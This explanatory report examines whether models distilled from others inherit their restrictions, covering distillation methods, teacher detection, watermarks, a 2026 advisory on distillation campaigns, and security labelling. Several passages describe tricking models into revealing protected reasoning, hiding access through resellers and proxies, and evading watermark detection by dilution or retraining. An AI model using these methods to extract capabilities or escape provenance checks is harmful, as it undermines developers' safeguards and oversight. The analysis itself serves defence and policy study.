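# Whether distilled models inherit the restrictions of the models they were distilled from

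## Distillation, and the kinds of restriction a model can carry

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers developed the modern form in 2015 for image and speech recognition, to transfer what a large model had learned to a smaller one that costs less to run. AI companies now routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Academic researchers distil commercial models too, and so do some of the companies' competitors, usually without permission.

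A teacher model often comes with restrictions. Its developer may keep it on guarded machines, a government may limit its export, its terms of service may forbid certain uses, and its training may lead it to refuse some requests. Distillation doesn't copy the teacher, but the student can learn to do much of what the teacher does. Which of the teacher's restrictions the student carries depends on the kind of restriction, what the student took from the teacher, and what "inherit" means, since the word covers two different questions.

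### What passes from the teacher to the student

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. The developer gives the model an input, compares its output with a target, and changes the weights slightly so that the next output is closer to the target. The target usually comes from collected data, but in distillation it comes from the teacher. The forms of distillation differ in what the teacher supplies.

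In the original form the teacher supplies probabilities. Suppose a person has labelled a picture "cat". The label contains nothing else for a student to learn. A teacher looking at the same picture might give cat 0.72, fox 0.20, dog 0.06 and rabbit 0.02, in the example that Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, use. From those four numbers a student can learn that this cat looks rather like a fox and hardly at all like a rabbit. The standard training objective adds two penalties together:

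loss = cross-entropy(label, student) + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

Cross-entropy is large when the student gives the correct label a low probability. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the classes, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. The number λ sets how much weight the teacher's probabilities get. A student that answered 0.90 cat, 0.04 fox, 0.04 dog and 0.02 rabbit would have the label right, but the cross-entropy term would still push it towards 1.00 for cat. The KL term, about 0.19 here, would push it to shift some probability from cat to fox.

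The extra information can make a student much more accurate. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a speech model on 3% of their recordings. With ordinary labels, it classified 44.5% of the test frames (short slices of audio) correctly. With probabilities from a teacher trained on all the recordings, it reached 57.0%, against 58.9% for a model trained on the full set. The student thus gained most of the accuracy that the other 97% of the data would have added, without training on any of it. This is a reason to doubt that the effects of restricted training data stay with the teacher.

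With a language model, the classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary, and the teacher gives a new list of probabilities at every position in the text. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) averages the KL divergence over the positions. At two bytes a number, the list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes up 200 kilobytes at each position, so *Let the Data Decide* (2026) keeps only the k highest scores in each list. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the teacher's activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes before producing its output.

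Sampled answers are much simpler to get. Somebody sends the teacher prompts, collects the responses, and trains the student to reproduce them. This is the usual method with language models today, and it needs only text. Researchers call it black-box distillation, while white-box distillation uses the teacher's probabilities (*Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection*, 2026). Both methods teach the student the same thing, but sampled answers add noise. A sampled answer shows one token where the full list shows them all, but a teacher that gives "fox" a probability of 0.20 will write "fox" about one time in five. Sampling therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities and leads to the same training objective, as Lu (2025) points out in *On-Policy Distillation*.

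Lu also describes two ways distillation can fail. The student trains only on situations the teacher gets into, so an early mistake can lead it into situations its training never covered, where its errors compound. It may also learn the teacher's style and confidence without learning to be as accurate. Both are reasons not to infer a student's abilities from its teacher's.

Reasoning traces are the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. A student trained on them learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) compares students that learned coding and defensive security work from a teacher's exact traces with students that learned from high-level summaries of those traces (summarised in O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). The students with the exact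 traces did better. This gives developers a reason to hide the traces, and tricking a model into revealing them has become harder. On OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Finally, the teacher can mark answers that the student writes. If the teacher provides only scores, the student's training text may not contain any sentences the teacher wrote. Lu compares the options to learning chess. Training on the teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Getting one mark for a whole answer is like hearing only whether you won, while getting a mark for every token is like having a coach grade each of your moves from "blunder" to "brilliant". The teacher can also explain its marks. *Issue Brief*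 (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that outsiders ask models for their whole marking method, including the criteria and how they spot errors, because that reasoning is also useful training material.

None of these forms of distillation requires the teacher's weights. Fang and colleagues treat the teacher as a black box whose parameters the student's developer never sees. They add that seeing the parameters would not help much, because those of a teacher and a student of different size or structure don't correspond one to one. Hostile distillation doesn't require the weights either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who extracted protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

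This also limits what a distiller gets. Toner told the senators that no one can steal an entire model through distillation. Someone who steals the weights immediately has all of the model's capabilities and can modify it freely, while a distiller gets training material and still has to supply the rest of the training process.

### Five kinds of restriction

Restrictions on a model fall into five kinds, according to what they limit.

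1. Who may hold the weights. These are security rules about staff, machines and buildings. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes and calls them the property that AI companies most need to protect.
2. Where the weights may be sent. Export rules limit transfers to particular countries or recipients, and they can bind somebody who holds the weights quite lawfully.
3. Who may query the model, and for what. In February 2026 Anthropic offered no commercial access to its model Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Rules on purpose work in a similar way: under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), a user who breaks the rules can lose access.
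4. What a licence or contract allows. Such terms can govern what people do with a model's weights or answers long after they have obtained them. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. A permissive licence does the opposite, and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation under one as authorised.
5. What the model itself refuses. A model that declines to help with a weapon does so because of its training. This is a behaviour, and it sits in the weights.

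The same prohibition can appear in more than one of these forms. In a June 2026 passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic announced that it would back up its contractual ban on building competitors with technical measures that quietly make Claude less effective at such work, in an estimated 0.03% of traffic. The contract binds customers wherever they use the answers, but the technical measures work only on requests that pass through Anthropic's systems. The content filters that providers run around their models are limited in much the same way, so a student trained on the answers learns from text that passed the filter but does not inherit the filter itself.

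Distillation therefore affects the five kinds of restriction differently. Rules about holding or sending weights apply to a file, and distillation doesn't move that file, so a student can be trained without breaking a rule that covers only the teacher's weights. Query rules and contracts can address distillation directly, because a distiller asks the teacher questions and reuses the answers. Refusals may involve no rule, only a behaviour that the student has or lacks.

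### Two senses of "inherit"

A student model can inherit a restriction in two senses. First, the rule may apply to the student. Whether it does is a question of norms, which one answers by reading the rule and the record of how the student was made. Second, the student may inherit what the restriction protects, which can be a capability, some data, or a behaviour such as refusing. That is a question of fact and requires examining the student itself.

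A distilled model can fall under a restriction without having the capability that prompted it, or have the capability without falling under the restriction. Suppose a company has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and orders its staff to keep any model they train on its outputs inside a secure network. One team trains a small student on the model's translations of restaurant menus. The order covers this student, even though the training made it no better at finding flaws. Meanwhile, a customer posts thousands of the model's flaw reports online, and a stranger trains a student on them. This student has learned some of what the company wanted to contain, but the order doesn't cover it because it applies only to the company's staff.

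Much of the public argument about distillation concerns the factual sense, particularly the possibility that capabilities pass to the student but safeguards do not. In February 2026 Anthropic called it unlikely that illicitly distilled models would keep the original's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum similarly expects a student to keep strong coding abilities while learning little of the teacher's safety training. By October, companies had released distilled models that come close to the best available without comparable safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). These views come from developers with a commercial interest in stopping distillation. That does not make them wrong, but a release without good safeguards may reflect what the distillation failed to carry over, what the student's developer did not add afterwards, or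 both, and the release alone does not show which.

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), from the startup CTGT, reports a more direct test, with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. On 76 pairs of questions, the teacher scored about 45 points higher for censorship on the China-sensitive questions than on their matched controls. Students trained on its outputs got better at financial reasoning but showed no more censorship than the American model they started from. So a student can gain ability from a teacher without inheriting its censorship, at least when the training aims at one specialised field. The result may not hold for students trained on a broad range of the teacher's answers, or for refusals within the field being taught.

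In the same experiment, a student that learned from its own outputs did as well on finance as one that learned from the more advanced Chinese teacher. A better score after distillation therefore does not prove that the student inherited the improvement from its teacher.

### The running example

This report uses one invented example throughout. The teacher is closed, meaning its developer sells access to it but does not release the weights. The student starts from a base model whose weights another developer has published, and trains in a single pass on tokens the teacher generated.

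| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 trillion, at 8 bits each | – | 4×10²⁶ |
| Student's published base | 32 billion | 15 trillion | about 2.9×10²⁴ |
| Distillation of the student | the same 32 billion | 2 billion, from the teacher | about 3.8×10²⁰ |

The student's operation counts come from a common rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens. This gives 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion for the base and 6 × 32 billion × 2 billion for the distillation. The distillation took 1/7,500 as many operations as training the base, so nearly all the computing behind the student happened before the teacher was involved. It took roughly a millionth as many operations as training the teacher.

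In variant A, the teacher's own developer makes the student, so the developer can use every form of distillation, including those that use full probabilities and activations. At 8 bits per parameter, the teacher's weights fill one terabyte. The full probabilities for 2 billion tokens, at the 200 kilobytes per token worked out earlier, would fill 400 terabytes, so the developer would in practice store a shortened list. Keeping only the top 50 scores at each position, with six bytes for each score and its token together, would take 600 gigabytes.

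In variant B, an outsider trains the student using only what the teacher's public interface returns. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) treats generated text as the baseline that an interface provides. Many providers also used to return token probabilities but have since restricted them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the raw reasoning of some models with summaries. The outsider can still ask the teacher to grade the student's answers, but grading every token generally requires token probabilities. The outsider receives mostly plain text, and 2 billion tokens of it take up about 8 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of the teacher's weights.

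The two students have the same base, size and operation count, but their makers are under different restrictions. The developer in variant A is subject to whatever security rules protect the teacher. The outsider in variant B was never subject to those rules, but had to accept the terms of service to open an account.

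## Finding out what a model was distilled from

Nobody can apply a teacher model's restrictions to a student without knowing that the two are connected. The student's developer knows this and only has to record it. Everyone else must infer it from the student's behaviour or the teacher's logs. The methods for doing so are much better at picking the teacher from a short list than at telling whether a model was distilled.

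### What the developer should record

The teacher's name is not enough. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, trace the models and datasets behind a release through papers, model cards and code. For each link they store the most specific version that the evidence supports, a description in plain words of what the earlier model did, and the passage that backs the claim. A developer can document its own student in the same way. For variant B of the running example, the record might look like this:

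| Item | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Exact version and the dates of the queries | One name can cover several models |
| Access | Account holder, route (direct or through a reseller), copy of the terms then in force | Terms change, and they bind whoever accepted them |
| Prompts | 2 million coding questions, with the system prompt | They limit what the student could have learned |
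| Filters | Automatic tests removed wrong answers, and another model scored the rest | The scoring model shaped the data and may have terms of its own |
| Starting weights | The published 32-billion-parameter base, with a checksum | The base brings its own licence and lineage |
| Earlier teachers | Every model known to have written or filtered data for the base or the teacher | Their restrictions may reach this student too |

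Models that only filter or judge data are easy to leave out of documentation and very hard to identify later, because they leave little or no trace in the student's weights. They are also common. For four well-documented releases, Adhikesaven and colleagues verified 350 links in which something generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data, and only 28 in which one model's weights came from another's.

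### Testing for an undisclosed teacher

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, put themselves in the position of an auditor who can download the student and query several candidate teachers. The auditor has no training data and doesn't know which form of distillation the developer used. For image classifiers the method goes like this:

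1. The auditor trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into images, until the student classifies its images with confidence. The images must also reproduce the averages and variances that the student's layers stored during training. They therefore resemble the student's training data, which the auditor has never seen.
2. The student and every candidate teacher classify these images. For each image the auditor computes the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the candidate's, and takes one divided by that number.
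3. The auditor averages these scores for each candidate and names the one with the highest average.

Suppose the divergences on two images are 0.1 and 0.5 for candidate A, and 0.25 and 0.25 for candidate B. Each candidate's score is the average of the reciprocals, so A scores (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and B scores (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The method picks A, although B is closer on average. A few near-exact matches count for more than general similarity, which seems right, since any two competent classifiers will be broadly similar.

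With 100 generated images, the method identified the right teacher 87% of the time among four candidates on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and 75% of the time among three on the larger ImageNet. But it always picks the best candidate, even if none of them is the teacher. Shi and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version on models that generate images from text, which classified up to 86% of 30 teacher–student pairs correctly. Only ten of those pairs were genuine, so always answering "no" would have scored 67%.

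The method fails when the teacher's influence is weak. When the teacher's probabilities had less than half the weight in the training loss, the student was sometimes no closer to its teacher than to an independently trained model of the same design. Shi and colleagues tested only image models and left language models to future work.

Language models call for a different comparison, because any good model finds some text easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, therefore ask how much better the student predicts a candidate's text than an earlier version of the same model did:

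score = loss(earlier version) − loss(student)

The loss is the average penalty per token, and it is lower when a model predicts the text better. If the loss on teacher A's answers fell from 1.9 to 1.4 between versions, and the loss on teacher B's fell only from 1.9 to 1.7, A is more likely to be the teacher. This method identified the right teacher among four candidates for all 19 students the researchers had trained, and among ten candidates for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one set of runs, 32 training examples from the teacher were enough to identify it.

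The method was worse at deciding whether the list included the student's teacher at all. The auditor needs a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the runner-up, and the right threshold depends on the teacher. Accuracy was 83% when the researchers set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, and 61% when they did not. In the harder setting, when they removed the true teacher from the list for each of the 19 students, the test incorrectly identified another model as the teacher five times. The method also relies on reasoning traces. It never identified DeepSeek-R1 when the auditor had only R1's final answers.

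The student in variant B would be an awkward case because it learned mostly from plain answers, even though its public base gives the auditor an ideal earlier version to compare it with. In the experiment, the students of Llama 3.3 70B also learned from plain answers, since it was the one teacher that wrote no reasoning traces. The method picked Llama out of the list every time, but its lead over the other candidates was large enough for a yes-or-no verdict for only one student of seven.

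An auditor can also train comparison models. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) trained some models on the teacher's reasoning traces and others only on reference answers, then checked which group the suspect model resembled. They identified every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but the study was preliminary and used one teacher and one type of student.

### Marks planted in the teacher

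The developer of a teacher model can make detection easier by adding a mark before anyone distils the model. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents PROSE, a method designed to survive distillation, which puts the mark in the structure of a sentence's meaning. The developer chooses a subject, such as school mathematics, and a private set of patterns for how the concluding sentence relates a calculation to its result, while the words and numbers can vary freely. The developer then fine-tunes the model on an equal mix of answers that follow the patterns and ordinary answers, so that the patterns appear only in that subject.

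To check a suspect, the developer asks it 100 new mathematics questions and counts the conclusions that fit a pattern. Unmarked models produce a fit by chance at most 2.95% of the time, by the researchers' estimate. To keep false accusations below one in a thousand, they set the threshold at

100 × 0.0295 + √(100/2 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5, rounded up to 22.

They then trained students on 1,000 of the marked model's answers and varied how many were about mathematics. With 50 such answers, the student produced 57 fits. With none, the test found nothing, so a distiller can escape it by avoiding the marked subject. Five older kinds of fingerprint failed at every proportion. The result is impressive but narrow. The distillation experiment used a single model of 3 billion parameters, and only three unmarked models served as controls, which is weak evidence for a one-in-a-thousand error rate. Someone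 who worked out the private patterns could also remove them by training.

Some teachers now routinely watermark the text they produce. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several next words would do equally well, a secret key and the few preceding words determine which one is used. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check a long text for it. A student trained on such text learns some of the same word choices. In the experiments in *TextSeal* (2026), distilled students' predictions were skewed towards the words favoured by the key, well beyond the 1% significance threshold.

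That test used the student's own predictions. Detection is harder for an outsider who can only read what the student writes. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) distilled 1,200 students on mathematics. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an existing test that counts favoured words detected 29% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 1.3% when it depended on three.

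Their own test caught 79% and 45%. It computes the direction in which a small separate model would have to change to become more likely to write the suspect model's answers. It does the same for teacher text written under the real key and under each of 999 decoy keys. It then removes the directions that unmarked models have in common and ranks the keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's. The real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first by luck.

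Several things defeat this test:

- Dilution. With 10% or less of the training text watermarked, detection was no better than chance. It passed 90% once three quarters of the text was watermarked.
- Looking in the wrong place. An auditor who questioned the mathematics students on general chat found almost nothing.
- More training. After further training on unmarked reasoning text, the students' answers gave them away no more often than chance. A test with access to the weights and to the original training text still caught 82% of them, at a 1% false-positive rate.

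Mild compression and further reinforcement learning made little difference to the watermark. But it is also weak wherever the wording must be exact. Anthropic says code generally carries less of it than other text, and code is one of the main things distillers want.

Even a teacher that only scores the student's answers can leave a trace. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher's scores slightly favoured certain answer forms and solution strategies, and students acquired the preference without receiving any text from the teacher. Targeted removal weakened the trace.

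### False positives and chains

Even a small false-positive rate matters when an auditor screens many models. Suppose 10 models out of 1,000 learned from a watermarked teacher. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Chang and colleagues' test would detect about eight of them and wrongly flag one other model. At 5%, it would detect nine and wrongly flag about fifty.

Even a correct positive result from a watermark test shows only that the student trained on the teacher's text, not who requested that text. People post chatbot answers on web pages and share whole datasets of them, so a developer that collects web text will take in some of these without opening an account with the teacher's provider. In the supplement to its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately trained R1's base model on synthetic data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained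 many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Web text is a more plausible explanation for a match when the test is more sensitive, because a sensitive test picks up more accidental contact. Stray pages will rarely make up a tenth of a training set, so Chang and colleagues' test would probably miss them. Rawat and colleagues' test responded to 32 examples and PROSE to 50, but in both cases the examples came in a short final round of the student's training, where they have much more influence than they would among trillions of tokens of web text.

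Models can also be distilled in chains. Suppose a second developer trains a new model on the answers of the student in variant B. That developer can truthfully record an open 32-billion-parameter model as the teacher and never mention the closed model that taught it. Adhikesaven and colleagues found chains of up to eight links. In one, according to the main paper on DR Tulu, a research model, OpenAI models generated its training data. An appendix also mentions data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Someone who read only the main paper would not know to check Anthropic's terms. The researchers could trace only what developers had disclosed, so the chains may well be longer.

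Behavioural tests don't solve this, because they can mistake a teacher's own teacher for the model's direct teacher. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the most likely teachers appeared to be DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, two Chinese models. Both may have learned from OpenAI's o1, which is also a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS. Rawat and colleagues also had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison, and they called the result highly uncertain. They leave open which model their test would identify if one teacher wrote the data and another rewrote it. The practical remedy is for every developer to pass on the whole record it received along with its own entry.

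### The September 2026 advisory

The most prominent public claims about which models were distilled from which come from the US government. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly breached the providers' terms by gaining access through resellers, shared premium subscriptions, and proxy services known as "transfer stations" that hide the user's identity.

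For each company, it gives the teacher models, rough dates and, in most cases, the skills the company wanted. Some details appear to come from request logs or internal documents, such as the claim that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. But the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no sample prompts, account counts or tests of the finished models, so readers can't check from them the link the agencies draw between extraction and training.

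Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 500 tokens an answer, that would be 8 billion tokens, four times what the student in the running example trained on. Counts like these are good evidence that text was collected on a scale that makes sense for training, but they don't show which model, if any, was trained on it. Logs also miss some ways of collecting text, such as buying conversations that other people have had with the teacher. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls this an elusive vector.

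The list for DeepSeek has a problem with dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. V3 first appeared in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. Most of the listed teachers came out later:

| Public release | Teachers on the list | DeepSeek releases they could have influenced |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | All, including the first V3 and R1 |
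| February–May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 | At the earliest, the revised R1 of May 28, 2025 (for Claude 3.7, also the revised V3 of March) |
| July–August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | At the earliest, V3.1 of August 2025 |
| September 29, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Realistically, V3.2 of December 2025 |
| Unclear | "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | Depends on which models are meant |

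OpenAI has sold no models under the last two names. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, or to the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

At least eight of the 12 teacher models therefore cannot have contributed to the R1 that made DeepSeek famous. They could have contributed to later models released under the R1 and V3 names, which may be all the agencies mean. But Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the advisory covers, so either the period or the list is wrong. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) describes the list as the models each company "targeted", which is a safer reading than taking it as a record of what each DeepSeek model learned from.

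The dates also weaken the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the first V3, so of the teachers that can be dated, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have produced data whose cost it leaves out.

None of this clears DeepSeek. Rawat and colleagues found signs that R1 had learned from o1 or an early version of QwQ, including an o1-like use of unusual characters. They regard this evidence as preliminary, and o1 isn't on the advisory's list for DeepSeek.

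The more specific claim about Kimi K3 is that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, so Moonshot had about three months at most before the advisory appeared. That is a short time but possible, since distillation can be a short last stage of training. The watermark probably can't show whether the claim is true. In mid-August Anthropic was still working to add it to models launched before August 2, so text taken from Fable 5 in its first two months would not be watermarked. A better test would be Rawat and colleagues' comparison of K3 with an earlier Kimi model. Anthropic is well placed to run this test because it has Fable 5's full reasoning traces, but it would need token probabilities from both Kimi models.

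Proof that one model was distilled from another does not necessarily mean that anyone broke a rule. For example, Moonshot's list of teachers includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone may distil because OpenAI published its weights under a permissive licence.

Moonshot's own training records would help show what Kimi K3 learned from, if they are as complete as the one described above. The Chinese government's threat of "countermeasures" in response to the prospect of American restrictions, which Martindale reported on September 18, has no bearing on that question.

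## Passing labels from teacher to student

A good lineage record shows what went into a student model, but someone still has to work out which of the restrictions on those inputs the student should inherit. Computer security has had a default answer since the 1970s. Under information-flow control, every piece of data has a label, and anything computed from it gets a label at least as strict. This rule is severe for distillation, because the student inherits every restriction on the teacher, the prompts, the filters and the base model.

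### Why guarding files is not enough

In the early 1970s the US Air Force was paying for research into computers that people with different security clearances could share. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began what became one of the most influential models of the problem. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates it as two rules:

- **No reading up.** A user may read a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification.
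- **No writing down.** A program working at one level may not write to a file at a lower level. Bell and LaPadula named this the \*-property, pronounced "star property".

The second rule forbids a program from having read access to a secret file and write access to an unclassified one at the same time, whether or not it copies anything. Such a program could copy the secret into the unclassified file. Bell (1974) argues, in a later volume of the *Secure Computer Systems* series, that the system would then no longer control who saw the secret, because it would still list the second file as unclassified.

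A distillation job has this kind of double access, because it reads the teacher's answers and writes the student's weights. If the answers are labeled secret, the job may write the student only to a location labeled secret, however little the student learns from them. Bell exempted trusted programs, but only after someone had shown that they would not mix information from different levels. That would be hard to show for a training job, because its purpose is to move information from the answers into the weights.

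Rushby quotes Bell and LaPadula as expecting their model to be used for the "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself". A file of weights is a container in this sense. Distillation passes information to the student without moving the file, so tracking what is passed on requires rules about the information itself.

### The order on labels and the join

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) provides them. Its model starts with a set of labels and an order on them. A ≤ B means that information labelled A may flow into something labelled B, which makes B at least as strict as A. The order has to be transitive: if A ≤ B and B ≤ C, then A ≤ C. Otherwise one could get round a ban on moving data from A to C by moving it through B.

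Anything computed from two inputs gets the join of their labels, written A ⊕ B. Two conditions define it:

1. A ≤ A ⊕ B and B ≤ A ⊕ B.
2. If A ≤ C and B ≤ C, then A ⊕ B ≤ C.

The first condition makes the join strict enough for both inputs, and the second makes it no stricter than necessary. A finite set of labels forms a lattice if every pair has a join and the set has a least strict label.

With simple levels such as confidential and secret, the join is the higher of the two. Labels can also be sets. In one of Denning's examples a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a file's label lists the kinds of record that went into it. Neither {medical} nor {financial} is stricter than the other, but a table that combines the two gets {medical, financial}, which is stricter than both. A system can use levels and sets together:

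(secret, {medical}) ⊕ (confidential, {financial}) = (secret, {medical, financial})

A result can have a label that none of its inputs had. This is common in distillation, where the teacher, the base model and the prompts often come from different owners with different rules.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Information flows explicitly when a program copies a value, or calculates with it and stores the result. In distillation, the teacher's answers flow explicitly into the training text and then into the student's weights.

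Information can also flow without being copied. If b is 1 before the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0" runs, anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was 0. This holds even when the program skips the assignment, because an unchanged b means that a was not 0. Denning calls this an implicit flow.

Filters on training data produce implicit flows. In the running example, the scoring model scores answers, and a program keeps those with high scores. The scoring model writes none of the student's training text, but the resulting file depends on its scores for every answer, including the discarded ones, so the file should carry the scoring model's label as well. In the *Radioactive Feedback* experiments, students picked up a teacher's preferences from its scores alone.

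Implicit flows are easy to miss if labels change only when a program writes something. Denning demonstrates this with a short program that she credits to Fenton. Here a is secret, while b and c start out as false and unrestricted:

1. If a is false, set c to true.
2. If c is false, set b to true.

If a is true, the first line does nothing, c stays false and unrestricted, and the second line sets b to true. If a is false, the first line sets c to true and labels it secret, so the second line does nothing and b stays false. Either way, b ends up equal to a but is still unrestricted, so the secret leaks without the tracking detecting it.

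Denning's solution is to analyse the program in advance and raise the label of everything a condition could have affected, whichever way it turns out. For a filter, this means labelling the whole output file, even if the filter removes nothing. The output then has the same contents as the input but a stricter label, because anyone who knows that a filter ran can tell that the scoring model approved every answer.

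### Noninterference

Labels are a bookkeeping method. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define the property that the bookkeeping should guarantee. Take any sequence of commands w, given by all the users of a system. Delete every command given by a group G and run the sequence again. G does not interfere with user u if, for every possible w,

what u sees after w = what u sees after w without G's commands

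In a system with clearance levels, nothing that highly cleared users do may change what less cleared users see. This definition covers both explicit and implicit information flows because it compares only outputs.

The idea can be applied to distillation by training the teacher twice, with different restricted data each time, and then training a student from each teacher in the same way. If the students come out the same whatever the restricted data was, that data doesn't interfere with the student. The speech experiment by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean was close to this test, and their student seemed to benefit from recordings that only its teacher was trained on. The comparison was not exact, because the other model had no teacher, and a teacher trained only on the student's own recordings might also have helped a little.

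Noninterference is too demanding a standard to apply to a whole teacher, because a student unaffected by its teacher would have learned nothing from it. The useful question is whether a particular part of what went into the teacher can be kept from affecting the student.

### Labelling the running example

Suppose the teacher's weights have two restrictions: *guarded*, meaning they must stay on secure machines, and *export*, meaning they may not go to certain countries. In variant A, the developer distils its own teacher using prompts from the company's private code. In variant B, the outsider uses public coding questions but has accepted the provider's terms. Both variants use the same published base model and the same outside model to score answers. Each label is a set of restrictions, so the join of several labels contains every restriction that appears in any of them.

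| Step | Label in variant A | Label in variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | private code | none |
| Teacher | guarded, export | guarded, export |
| Answers | private code, guarded, export | guarded, export, provider's terms |
| Scoring model | scorer's terms | scorer's terms |
| Filtered answers | private code, guarded, export, scorer's terms | guarded, export, provider's terms, scorer's terms |
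| Published base | base licence | base licence |
| Student | private code, guarded, export, scorer's terms, base licence | guarded, export, provider's terms, scorer's terms, base licence |

In both variants, the student's label is the join of all the labels upstream. The developer in variant A could use the teacher's full probabilities, while the outsider in variant B got only text, but this difference doesn't affect the label. The amount of teacher output doesn't affect it either, since a single token would have led to the same label. Labels move only downstream, so the published base keeps its original label and anyone else can go on using it.

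The plain rule is far from ordinary practice in Variant B, where every answer shown to a customer is guarded even though the provider sells those answers to the public. Selling them in effect lowers their label, which security researchers call declassification, but the plain rule does not account for this. The label also does not reach the outsider, who receives only plain text. The table therefore shows what the rule implies, not what is legally binding.

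A developer applying the rule can either let the student's label rise as data comes in or fix the label in advance and reject any data that doesn't fit. Denning argues that a practical system needs some fixed labels, because if clearances could rise too, an unclassified user could get a higher one by opening a top secret file. A fixed label also suits a student that the developer plans to publish. If the only restriction the developer will accept is the base licence, the first guarded answer fails the check before any training. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* automates this kind of check for ordinary software, with a compiler that can prove that a program's nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential inputs.

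The lineage record may need its own label. Bell noticed that a directory containing a file with a secret name must also be secret, because anyone who can read the directory can read the name. Similarly, a record that names an unreleased teacher reveals that the teacher exists. This complicates the advice to pass the whole record on to the next developer.

### Why deleting words does not remove the label

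If the team in variant A deletes every line that mentions a private project, the remaining text still comes from the guarded teacher and the private prompts, and would change if they changed. Deletion is a computation on labelled data, and Denning labels a function's result according to the labels of its inputs, whether the function copies those inputs or discards most of them. The choice of what to delete is also an implicit flow, since a conspicuous gap shows that there was something to hide.

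There are practical reasons for this strictness. A word list catches only the words its author thought of, and the information may not be in particular words at all. Watermarks, for example, can pass from teacher to student through choices between ordinary words. Even if a team removes the product names from a set of reports on software flaws, a student trained on those reports can still learn what dangerous code looks like.

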